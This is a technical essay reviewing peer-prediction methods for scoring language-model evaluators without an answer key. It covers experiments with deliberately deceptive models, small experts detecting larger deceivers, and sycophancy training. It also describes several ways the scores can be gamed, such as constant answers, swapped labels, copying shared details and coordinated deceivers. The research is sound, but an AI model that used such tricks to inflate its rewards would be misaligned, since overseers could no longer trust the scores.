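In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle from a 1982 American college admissions test. The puzzle is to find how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but 3 seems obvious, and even the people who set the puzzle got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has little reason to expect others to say 4. Predictions of other people's answers can therefore reveal who knows more, even to a judge who cannot solve the puzzle.

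It would not work to reward participants for predicting others and for being hard to predict themselves, because they could predict honestly and answer at random. The method therefore asks participants only for answers and leaves the predictions to another model. The *source* is the evaluator whose answer the method is scoring, and the *target* is its peer. The *expert* is a separate model that estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source earns

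$$\ln\Pr(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\ln\Pr(\text{target's answer})$$

A source scores well if its answer makes the target's answer easier for an expert to predict. Participants take turns in both roles, and each participant's final score is its average score as a source. They earn nothing as targets, but they aren't told which role an answer will serve in. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) contrasts this use of an expert with its own mechanism, whose designer already knows what each type of agent believes about the others.

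In the running example, an expert that knew the prior and the accuracy of the signals would give these scores:

| | Target reports High | Target reports Low |
|---|---|---|
| Source reports High | 0.0645 | −0.1150 |
| Source reports Low | −0.1150 | 0.1632 |

Weighted by how often honest evaluators give each pair of reports, the average score is

$$0.41\times 0.0645-0.42\times 0.1150+0.17\times 0.1632\approx 0.0059$$

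This is the mutual information between their signals. The same holds in general, because $\Pr(t\mid s)/\Pr(t)$ equals $\Pr(s,t)/(\Pr(s)\Pr(t))$, and the average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information.

The source cannot affect the subtracted term, so its incentives are the same as under the logarithmic payments in Miller and colleagues' original method. After the source sees Low, its expected score is 0.0094 if it reports Low and −0.0158 if it reports High. The subtraction matters when reports carry no information. If everyone always reports High and the expert knows this, both probabilities are 1 and everyone scores 0.

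The table is also symmetrical, because an expert that follows Bayes' rule gives two participants the same score whichever of them is the source. The score therefore does not capture the asymmetry in the circle puzzle. A participant that knows more can score higher than the others only by sharing more information with the rest of the group.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts have a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher payoff. The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice, to show that distorting either the source's answer or the target's cannot raise the mutual information. As with other rewards of this type, participants can earn as much by swapping labels as by being honest.

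This guarantee assumes that the expert knows which strategies the participants are using. If everyone always says High but the expert still believes they are honest, each participant earns 0.0645 every time, about 11 times the honest average. In the experiments, the expert was a fixed model that could learn about the participants' strategies only from a few examples in its instructions.

The theorem is that honesty maximises every agent's reward, but the proof covers only participants. An expert's reward is the sum of the logarithms of its two probabilities, which is a proper scoring rule. In the running example, this averages about −1.32 if the participants are honest and 0 if they always say High, since a constant answer is perfectly predictable. Qiu and colleagues adapted a 2023 method by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, which multiplies the subtracted term in the source's score by 3.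 With that multiplier, the combined reward of the source and expert is twice the mutual information, so honesty maximises it. Qiu and colleagues dropped the multiplier to make the scores more stable, so honesty no longer maximises the combined reward. This does no harm while the expert is fixed. But their slides list training all three roles together as future work, and without the multiplier, the total reward would be highest when everyone gave the same predictable answer.

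A second theorem allows different priors. If participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population, and both groups are large enough, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that with high probability nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by lying. Intuitively, a lie that exploits one expert's odd beliefs will not work on a large and varied panel.

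The required groups can be very large. Suppose evaluators' priors for a good reform range from 0.7 to 0.9, and the ministry wants 95 percent confidence that an evaluator gains at most 0.0059 by lying, which equals an honest evaluator's average score. By the theorem's formula, the ministry needs about 4,900 participants and as many experts. One step in the proof divides by $\epsilon^2$, which would make these numbers even larger. The requirement also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which alone would raise it roughly a thousandfold for free text of up to about 1,000 characters. Groups this large are sufficient and may not be necessary, but the experiments used only a handful of models, so the theorem offers them little support.

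### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, science, medicine, law and philosophy. The questions came from standard tests, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. They rewrote multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and the score covered the whole answer, including the reasoning.

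For each question, the researchers gave the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, to show how each tended to respond, followed by the new question and the source's answer. They calculated the probability that the expert would write the target's exact answer, then repeated the calculation with the source's answers removed.

For the training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. To undo the damage, they had four copies of the original model answer questions and instructed one of them to deceive. A model with 135 million parameters acted as the expert. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score.

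The damaged model regained most of its lost accuracy with peer-prediction scores, but less with verdicts from an LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. Small models that cannot grade an answer can apparently still produce useful scores by predicting one answer from another.

However, three of the four participants were honest, so a lie would usually be the answer least like the others. The researchers also scored all the answers before training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones scored well, as it would in reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether models would stay honest when trained to maximize the score. The same training also did little to improve a Llama model that had not first learned to deceive.

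### Small experts and large deceivers

In another set of experiments, all the participants were copies of the same model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted which answers were honest.

LLM-as-a-judge failed against much larger deceivers, but peer prediction did better as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened. It still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. An expert with 135 million parameters detected deception better than a judge with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues call this *inverse scaling*, because a weaker supervisor gives better results. Adding participants also helped, as did combining experts, particularly when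 each expert's weight was inversely proportional to its size.

To check whether the method simply favours answers that resemble those of an honest majority, the researchers used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families. They also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human approval. The same trend appeared in both tests. However, none of these models had been trained to fool the expert, and a model rewarded with these scores would have a reason to learn to do so.

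The method takes more compute than using a judge. A run over the full set of questions with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge of that size grading one model.

### The juror explanation

Qiu and colleagues explain inverse scaling by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror who understands the case as well as the defendant can work out most of it alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A juror who understands much less has to rely on the informant. Honest testimony then helps a lot and a lie does a lot of harm, so the gap between the scores for honest and deceptive testimony grows.

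If this is right, the method should work best with a small expert and large participants, and worst with a large expert and small participants. Qiu and colleagues' data allow a test. They paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher, which would be 50 percent of the time by chance. The table shows the results for participants from the Qwen2.5 family.

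| Expert | 0.5B participants | 1.5B participants | 3B participants | 7B participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 71% | 66% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 67% | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 69% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen 3B | 50% | 62% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 81% | 75% | 74% |

The three smallest experts generally did better with larger participants, as the explanation predicts. But the best result in the table came from the largest expert judging participants about a fifth of its size, even though an expert that much larger should hardly need an informant. The 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than guessing with participants more than twice its size. The choice of expert made more difference than the gap in size between expert and participant. Averaged over all pairings of these five models, including those with the smallest as a participant, the honest copy won 72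 percent of the time when the expert was smaller than the participant and 67 percent when it was larger.

The theory doesn't explain these results either. If only two participants are scored, and only on each other's answers, an expert that follows Bayes' rule would give both the same score on every question. The honest copy can win 80 percent of the time only because real language models violate Bayes' rule in a way that happens to favour honest answers. This pattern may be useful, but nobody has explained why it is missing from the 3-billion-parameter model when larger and smaller models in the same family show it.

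### Where the scores mislead

Detecting a model that has been told to lie is easier than telling which of several honest answers is right. Qiu and colleagues also measured how well scores for individual answers correlated with correctness, using participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They included a simpler method that scored answers by their consistency as another comparison.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | LLM-as-a-judge |
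|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked best when the expert or judge was small. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, while a judge of the same size had the highest correlation in the table. Using that judge directly would therefore have worked better than peer prediction.

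Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to the statistic, which compares a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that explains only a little. If a normally distributed score perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.80. The statistic also can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

The logarithm may partly explain the negative values. Suppose a capable expert gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 before reading anything. A source that makes the target's correct answer certain then scores only ln(1/0.95), or 0.05. If both participants give the same wrong answer, to which the expert gave a probability of 0.05, the source can score up to ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. Ranking individual answers by score would then favour shared mistakes, although honesty could still be each participant's best strategy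 on average. Qiu and colleagues did not test this possibility.

The results look better after averaging over many questions. When Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions and a 7-billion-parameter model acted as the expert, the larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between a model's average score in a domain and its accuracy there was 0.50, with large differences between subjects:

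| Subject | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Three models and 85 domains give 255 data points, so the figures for single subjects may rest on only a few, but the contrast between the two broad groups, with 123 and 132 points, is hard to dismiss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. They also found that the method worked better for reasoning than for recalling facts. A worked solution contains steps that can help an expert predict another solution, whereas one model's answer to a trivia question may reveal little about what another remembers.

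In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. The deceivers had not agreed on what to say, although they were copies of one model following the same instructions.

With a 360-million-parameter expert, the results still favoured honesty when two participants were deceptive, but the measurements conflicted when three were. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how each participant's score would have changed if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. On average, honesty scored higher even with three deceivers. A participant can therefore have an incentive to be honest and still rank below the deceivers. The training experiment relied on rankings, since it taught the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

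### Other training experiments

Later work has used related rewards without rerunning this method. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt a user's opinion. Their model read a true-or-false question along with the user's view and produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The serum scored the responses against one another, and these scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. They describe the study by Qiu and colleagues as the closest to their own.

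Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model changed its answer in response to the user's view 23 percent of the time on 100 test questions. After training, the rate fell to 4 percent, and accuracy on questions that included the user's view rose from 80 to 93 percent. Rewarding correct answers directly worked about as well. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers cut the rate to 1 percent and used about an eightieth of the computing power.

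The effect did not carry over reliably to other models. On the same kind of test, three of four others showed no significant change. The fourth, Phi-3, improved for a while and then began giving the same answer with or without the user's view, so Mytsyk and colleagues used the correct answers to select an earlier version. In another run, which left out the reward for accurate predictions, the remaining reward led to an uninformative equilibrium in which the model gave the same answer to everything. A model that always says "true" never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect score for resisting sycophancy.

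Mytsyk and colleagues also tried Witkowski and Parkes's Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, under which honesty is an equilibrium even in small groups. It raised the share of changed answers by 11 percentage points, while the Peer Truth Serum, which has weaker guarantees, lowered it by 15 points. The theoretical guarantees were a poor guide to the effects of training. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that an extra reward for rare answers is what matters, though they trained each version only once. Because all 64 responses came from one model, the reward could at best bring out what that model already believed and could not correct a false belief.

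In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the answers before its own. They treated the last answer as a reference and scored each earlier answer by how much it raised the reference's probability, using the same difference of logarithms as Qiu and colleagues. They then trained each model on its own answers, giving less weight to those that best predicted the reference (0.27 for a score of 3 and 0.73 for a score of −3). Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, but because of this weighting, the gains are not evidence that rewarding informative answers works.

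### Questions without an answer key

The method by Qiu and colleagues could suit the ministry because it works on a single question, doesn't require the ministry to know a prior, and accepts full written assessments, so an evaluator could explain why it thinks the reform failed. But every question in the experiments had a known answer, and all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Judging a school reform is also more like the humanities questions, where the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy, than the mathematics questions.

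The ministry would also have to choose an expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. The ministry could use past reforms whose effects on employment researchers have measured, as Ollikainen did in Finland, provided the studies were not in the models' training data. It would then have to assume that the expert that worked best for employment would also work for well-being. Qiu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, since the same expert produced correlations of 0.82 in biology and −0.56 in general knowledge.

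As with reciprocal scoring, an evaluator may have no reason to report something that only it has noticed. In this case, the report would not help the expert predict what the others will write. Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse, which they hope will also make collusion harder, but they describe these remedies in their slides as heuristics, not robust solutions.

Peer prediction can rank a mistaken assessment above a correct one even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the reform failed, but three of four evaluators see High and one sees Low, and all report what they see. With the scores from the running example, each of the three scores 0.005 on average, and the one that was right scores −0.115. Reporting Low was still its best choice given what it knew. But if the ministry trained a model on the highest- and lowest-scoring assessments, as in the experiment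 with Llama, the model would learn to prefer a mistaken assessment.

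## Language-model judges scored by shared information

Qiu and colleagues' score depends on the probability that a language model would write a peer's exact answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, describe two earlier scores for written work that they helped develop. One version of GPPM, from 2024, splits a peer's text into separate statements and has a model estimate how strongly another text supports each one. GEM, from 2025, uses the same difference of logarithms as Qiu and colleagues. As *PromptNCE* (2026) notes, GEM needs the probability of every token (a word or part of a word). Some commercial providers do not reveal these probabilities.

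Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model a yes-or-no question: whether two texts come from the same source. An ordinary LLM judge has to pick the better text.

### The same-source test

Suppose several evaluators have written assessments of several hundred local reforms. The ministry shows a language model, the *critic*, assessments by two evaluators at a time and asks whether they are about the same reform (a real pair) or different reforms (a shuffled pair). The critic's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real pairs it identifies correctly, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of shuffled pairs it identifies correctly. The score is TPR + TNR − 1. A critic that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 0 on average, and one that makes no mistakes scores 1.

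This score has a ceiling. Reports $x$ and $y$ occur together with probability $p(x,y)$ in a real pair and $p(x)p(y)$ in a shuffled one. If $A$ is the set of pairs that the critic calls real, then

$$\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1=\sum_{(x,y)\in A}\bigl[p(x,y)-p(x)p(y)\bigr]$$

The sum is largest when $A$ contains exactly the pairs for which the difference is positive. Over all possible pairs the differences add up to zero, so the positive ones account for half of their total size. Therefore

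$$\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1\le\frac12\sum_{x,y}\bigl|p(x,y)-p(x)p(y)\bigr|$$

The right-hand side is the *total-variation mutual information* between the reports. On average, the estimate from any fixed critic is at most this value, and a poor critic's estimate is lower.

In the running example, each of the four differences has a size of 0.0256, so the total-variation mutual information is 0.051. The best critic calls a pair real when the two reports agree. It is correct on 58 percent of real pairs and 47.1 percent of shuffled ones, which gives a score of 0.051. Honest evaluators earn the same amount under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. A critic that calls a pair real only when both reports are High scores half as much. If everyone always says High, real and shuffled pairs look alike and every critic scores 0.

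Robertson and Koyejo treat the critic as a participant too, and reward it with the sum of the evaluators' scores. That sum cannot exceed the ceiling, so the critic maximizes its reward by telling the pairs apart as well as it can. By the data-processing inequality, evaluators cannot raise the ceiling by distorting their signals. In the experiments, however, the critic was a fixed model with a fixed prompt, so it did not learn from these rewards.

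### Certifying the score from a sample

The ministry sees only a sample of pairs and wants a number that the true amount of shared information almost certainly exceeds. For long texts, such a number is much harder to get with Shannon information, the logarithmic measure in earlier sections, than with total variation.

Suppose two evaluators always write the same text as each other, drawn from $m$ equally likely texts. Their Shannon information is $\ln m$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases, while their total-variation information is $1-1/m$, which approaches 1. If $m$ is much larger than $N^2$, a sample of $N$ pairs will probably contain no repeated texts. Such a sample looks the same whether there are a million possible texts or a trillion. The Shannon information is twice as large with a trillion, but the total-variation information is almost unchanged.

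Robertson and Koyejo turn this into a theorem. Methods that use only the pattern of repeated reports, and assume nothing about how common each report is, cannot reliably certify more Shannon information than $\ln(2kN^2)$ from $N$ pairs, where $1/k$ is an allowance for error. With 100 pairs and $k=20$, the limit is about 12.9. Certifying 30 would take at least 517,000 pairs at the same $k$. The corresponding limit for total variation is $1-1/(2kN^2)$, which is within 0.00001 of the maximum for 100 pairs and $k=20$.

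The theorem shows only that total variation avoids this particular obstacle. The critic answers only yes or no, so a small sample can be enough to estimate its average answers accurately. With 100 real and 100 shuffled pairs, the score's standard error is at most 0.071, which is precise enough to certify a score of 0.7 as high. But in the running example, the ministry would need about 750 pairs of each kind for the score of 0.051 to be two standard errors above zero. The limit on Shannon information doesn't matter in that example, because two High-or-Low reports can never share more than ln 2, or 0.69.

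### Tests on summaries, translations and reviews

Robertson and Koyejo used ten datasets: two of translations, seven of summaries and one of peer reviews of machine-learning papers. For each item, GPT-4o-mini produced about 30 versions, each under an instruction to be faithful to the source, change only the style, distort the content or make little effort. The same model then served as the critic and, with a different prompt, as an ordinary judge.

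They measured success by the area under the curve, which here is the probability that a pair of faithful texts scores higher than a faithful text paired with a distorted or careless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The same-source test scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on the translations and summaries, and did better than a judge that could see the source on eight of those nine datasets. On the peer reviews, which most resemble the ministry's assessments, the test scored only 0.54 and the judge 0.48.

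For one dataset, summaries of stories from Reddit, they also altered the texts in four ways that added nothing useful.

| Alteration | Same-source test | Judge with the source | Judge without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 | – |
| Changing the case of every fifth character | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Adding coded tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Padding with a row of X's | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
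| Inserting short markers at intervals | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

The same-source test scored 0.71 to 0.76 under manipulation, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for a judge that had the source. (The paper's abstract gives 0.70 to 0.77 for the test, which matches the results without manipulation.) Both methods lost about 0.04 on average across the four alterations, so the test's lead under manipulation came mostly from its higher score without manipulation.

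The alterations also raised the test's average score by 0.03 to 0.11. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because it applies to the true information, which the critic only estimates. Xu and colleagues show that if the critic's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$. They warn that the error may be large for manipulated texts unlike the critic's usual inputs.

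### Shared details and sound judgments

Robertson and Koyejo treat the score as a sign that a text has preserved information, and advise against ranking systems by it alone. In their results, the score did not reliably separate good text from bad. On news articles, summaries that invented conspiracy theories scored 0.62 and human-written summaries 0.64. On the machine-learning papers, careless reviews scored 0.89 and the real reviewers' reports 0.82. The ordinary judge did worse on the news articles, giving the conspiracy theories 0.70 and the human-written summaries 0.23 even when it could see the source.

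They add that the link between information and quality can fail under "adaptive strategies that add shared but unhelpful overlap". An evaluator might include as many details from the source as possible, whether or not they help the reader. They did not test such strategies. The ministry's evaluators could use one by copying each file's reference number into their assessments. The critic would then identify every real pair, and the score would be 1. The data-processing inequality does not prevent this, because the number is part of what the evaluators saw and copying it distorts nothing.

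Even without such tricks, the test measures the wrong thing for the ministry. Two assessments of the Finnish reform would mention the same years, municipalities and school tracks, so a critic could easily match them even if one called the reform a success and the other a failure. Xu and colleagues tested a similar case by reversing the verdicts of reviews while keeping their structure and vocabulary. The same-source score did not fall significantly in two of the three collections.

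### Comparing statements one at a time

Xu and colleagues got better results by breaking the peer's text into separate statements, as GPPM does. The critic judges whether the evaluator's text supports each statement. The score is the share of statements the evaluator's text supports in a peer's text on the same task, minus the share it supports in texts on other tasks. For example, an assessment that supports eight of ten statements about the same reform and one of ten about another reform scores 0.7. Generic remarks add little to the score because they support both kinds of statement.

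They compared this version with other scores on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In some tests, they made a text worse, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether its score fell significantly. In others, they rephrased the text, padded it or made its claims more extreme, and checked whether its score rose significantly. On four datasets, they also measured the correlation between scores and human ratings.

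| Scoring method | Failures when texts got worse (37 tests) | Failures under manipulation (30 tests) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Same-source test on whole texts | 15 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Statement by statement | 3 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Four ordinary judges | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 | 0.21 to 0.63 |

A score that barely responds to the text will pass the manipulation tests, so the whole-text version's perfect record on them means little given its 15 failures in the other tests. The statement version's record is more convincing, and it also detected reversed verdicts in all three collections of reviews. Its three failures all involved fluent texts that a model had written from little material, such as a headline and opening paragraph. Some ordinary judges scored such texts above the originals.

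The question the model was asked mattered more than which model was used. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the manipulation tests as an ordinary judge and none as the critic. But ordinary judges agreed best with human ratings. The statement version's advantage was also shown only for manipulations that Xu and colleagues chose in advance, and they recommend further tests in which an adversary searches for whatever raises the score. Five of the seven datasets included a trusted reference text for comparison, whereas the ministry would have only other evaluators' assessments.

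The original test is also expensive, since 30 evaluators make 435 pairs for every reform. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, found that an evaluator's score on an item is roughly the evaluator's ability minus the item's difficulty, so about a third of the scores are enough to estimate the rest. On summaries of medical papers, this left the ranking of 30 evaluators almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.97. The method reduces the cost but doesn't make the underlying scores more meaningful. The ranking separated faithful from problematic evaluators well for those summaries, with an area under the curve of 0.97, but poorly for peer reviews, at 0.65.

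### Repeated runs instead of peers

In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson (2026) replaces the other evaluators with repeated runs of the same one. The ministry runs an evaluator twice on the same file. If the verdicts differ, the evaluator loses 1 point. If they match, the ministry runs it on other randomly chosen files until it gives that verdict again, and its score is the number of files this takes, minus 1. An evaluator that always says High repeats its verdict on the first of these files, so it scores 0.

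The average payment equals a version of mutual information between the evaluator's verdicts and the files. In the running example, an evaluator whose mistakes vary randomly from run to run earns 0.109 on average, and the ministry needs only about three runs per payment.

This score measures how much a verdict reveals about the file, which may be unrelated to the reform's success. Suppose an evaluator says High whenever a file is longer than the median and Low otherwise. It never contradicts itself, so it scores 1 on average, about nine times as much as the evaluator that tries to judge the reform. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to explain a limit of its own measure. One model labels texts, a second tries to work out the rule from the labels and writes it down, and the first then applies the written rule to new texts.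 A rule about length passes easily from one model to the other, and so does a rule that is consistently wrong. Mutual information is also just as high if the second model's rule reverses all the labels, so the paper reports accuracy alongside it.

### The determinant as a payment

Total-variation information still has to be estimated, and the estimate is only as good as the critic. For evaluators that choose from a short list of verdicts, Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that needs neither a critic nor a large sample to have the right average. It uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. With two possible answers, this is the product of the two probabilities of agreement minus the product of the two probabilities of disagreement. In the running example, it is

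$$0.41\times 0.17-0.21\times 0.21=0.0256$$

If everyone always says High, the table has only one nonzero entry, so the determinant is 0. It is also 0 whenever the reports are independent. With two possible answers, the determinant's absolute value is half the total-variation mutual information.

If an evaluator reports High with probability $a$ after seeing High and $b$ after seeing Low, its strategy multiplies the determinant by $a-b$, whatever the peer does. The factor is 1 for honest reporting, −1 for swapping the labels and between those for any other strategy. For example, changing half of the Lows to High halves the determinant to 0.0128. With three or more answers, the determinant is 0 if an evaluator merges two of them. An evaluator that never distinguished failed reforms from mixed results would therefore score 0, whereas Shnayder and colleagues' mechanism could give it as high a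 score as an honest one.

To calculate the payment, the ministry divides the reforms into two groups and counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each group. It then multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. The average payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant, so no strategy can earn more than honesty. But squaring also removes the minus sign, so a single evaluator that swaps High and Low earns as much as if it were honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, it would lose 0.051 per task.

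Kong's method requires two tasks for each possible answer, so four reforms are enough for High and Low. No fixed number would be enough for Shannon information, because when a payment is based on a fixed number of reports, its average is a polynomial in the probabilities, and Shannon information is not (*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, 2026). In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove that with three or fewer tasks, no payment can match any useful measure of this kind on average. With two answers and four or five tasks, the determinant payment is the only one that can, apart from changes of scale. Dasgupta and Ghosh can use three tasks because they assume that honest evaluators tend to agree.

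Individual payments can be uninformative even when their average is correct. With four reforms in the running example, the payment is 0 about 95 percent of the time and otherwise 1 or −1. The average is 0.0026, and the ministry would need about 30,000 such groups for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Larger groups help, but payments will always be noisy when honest evaluators' signals are so weakly related.

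### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; presented at NeurIPS) applies Kong's determinant payment to language models. One model, the *generator*, answers multiple-choice questions and is sometimes told to answer wrongly. Three *discriminators* judge whether each answer is correct. Each discriminator receives the determinant payment, summed over its peers. The generator receives a reward when the majority verdict matches the kind of answer, correct or wrong, that it was supposed to give.

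After each round, a discriminator shifts its probabilities toward the verdicts that would have paid more:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(v)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(v)\,e^{\eta g(v)}$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of verdict $v$, $g(v)$ is the rate at which the reward rises as that probability increases, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which was 0.1 in the experiments. If $g$ is 2 higher for "correct" than for "incorrect", a discriminator's probability of "correct" rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The update changes only the models' probabilities for the questions at hand, not their weights.

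Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on a discriminator's *regret*, which is how much less total reward it receives than the best fixed policy would have received. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The experiments ran for ten rounds, after which the bound on average regret is still about a third of its initial value.

The proof assumes that policies stay close to honest reporting, and that in this region each further step toward honesty brings a smaller gain. The determinant payment violates the second assumption. It is proportional to $(a-b)^2$, so an evaluator halfway between ignoring its signal and reporting it honestly earns only a quarter of the honest payment, and its gains increase as it gets closer to honesty. An evaluator that starts near honesty will still move in the right direction, but for one that ignores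 its signal, $a=b$ and the payment's gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium, but it is unique only because the discriminators stay near honesty. Always reporting "correct" and swapping the labels are also equilibria.

The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC), exam questions (MMLU) and very hard science questions (GPQA). The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts or answers.

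| Questions | Best single discriminator before the game | Best alternative method | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC, challenging | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains over the best alternative method range from 3 to 11 percentage points, but the alternatives also combined the three models by majority vote, and two of the models were much weaker than the third. The gains over the best single model are 1 to 8 points. On GPQA, every method scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options.

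On MMLU, the three discriminators started with accuracies of 42, 46 and 63 percent, and all ended at 68 or 69 percent. This is impressive for models that were not given the correct answers, but it is unclear how much the determinant contributed. Chen and colleagues did not test the same discriminators and updates with a simple reward for agreement instead, so the improvement may come mostly from letting the models adjust to one another.

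They also assume that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. Models that run separately can still make the same mistake, and one of the discriminators was the same model as the generator. On one ARC question, the generator wrongly answered that a mouse running from a coyote shows learned behaviour. All three discriminators accepted this answer before the game, and two still accepted it afterwards.

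## A theorem on AI agents that report on one another

In the running example, honest reports are so weakly related that the ministry has to multiply its payments by hundreds or thousands to make reading the files worthwhile. That is expensive with people, but an AI agent's reward can be just a number in a training program, which a developer can multiply for free. Bergemann and colleagues, economists at Yale, Columbia and MIT, based a theorem on this in September 2026. They showed that if different kinds of agent have different beliefs about their peers, a designer can make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any behaviour the agents can carry out.

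### The reward

Most of the mechanisms described so far pay only for reports. Here the agents also act, for example by running code or placing trades. An agent's *type* is a full description of what it can do, what it wants, and what it believes about the world and the other agents. The designer lists the types it considers possible and decides what the agents should do for each combination of types. The agents report their types simultaneously, receive instructions and then act.

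Suppose an agent reports type $\hat t$, its peers report $\hat s$, and everyone follows the instructed actions $a$. The agent's reward is

$$\Lambda\Bigl[2\,\beta_{\hat t}(\hat s)-\sum_{s}\beta_{\hat t}(s)^2\Bigr]-u_{\hat t}(a)$$

Here $\beta_{\hat t}(s)$ is the probability that an agent of type $\hat t$ assigns to its peers having types $s$. The part in brackets is a proper quadratic scoring rule. As in Miller and colleagues' original method, it treats the agent's report as a prediction of its peers' reports. The score is twice the predicted probability of the peers' actual reports, minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. The number $\Lambda$ sets the scale.

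The last term, $u_{\hat t}(a)$, is what an agent of the reported type would gain from the instructed actions. Subtracting it makes an honest agent indifferent among the instructions it might receive. An agent that disobeys or reports a type not on the list receives a reward of minus infinity.

To see why honesty is best, suppose an agent's true beliefs about its peers are $p$ and it reports a type with beliefs $q$. If its peers are honest, its expected score before scaling is

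$$\sum_s p(s)^2-\sum_s\bigl(p(s)-q(s)\bigr)^2$$

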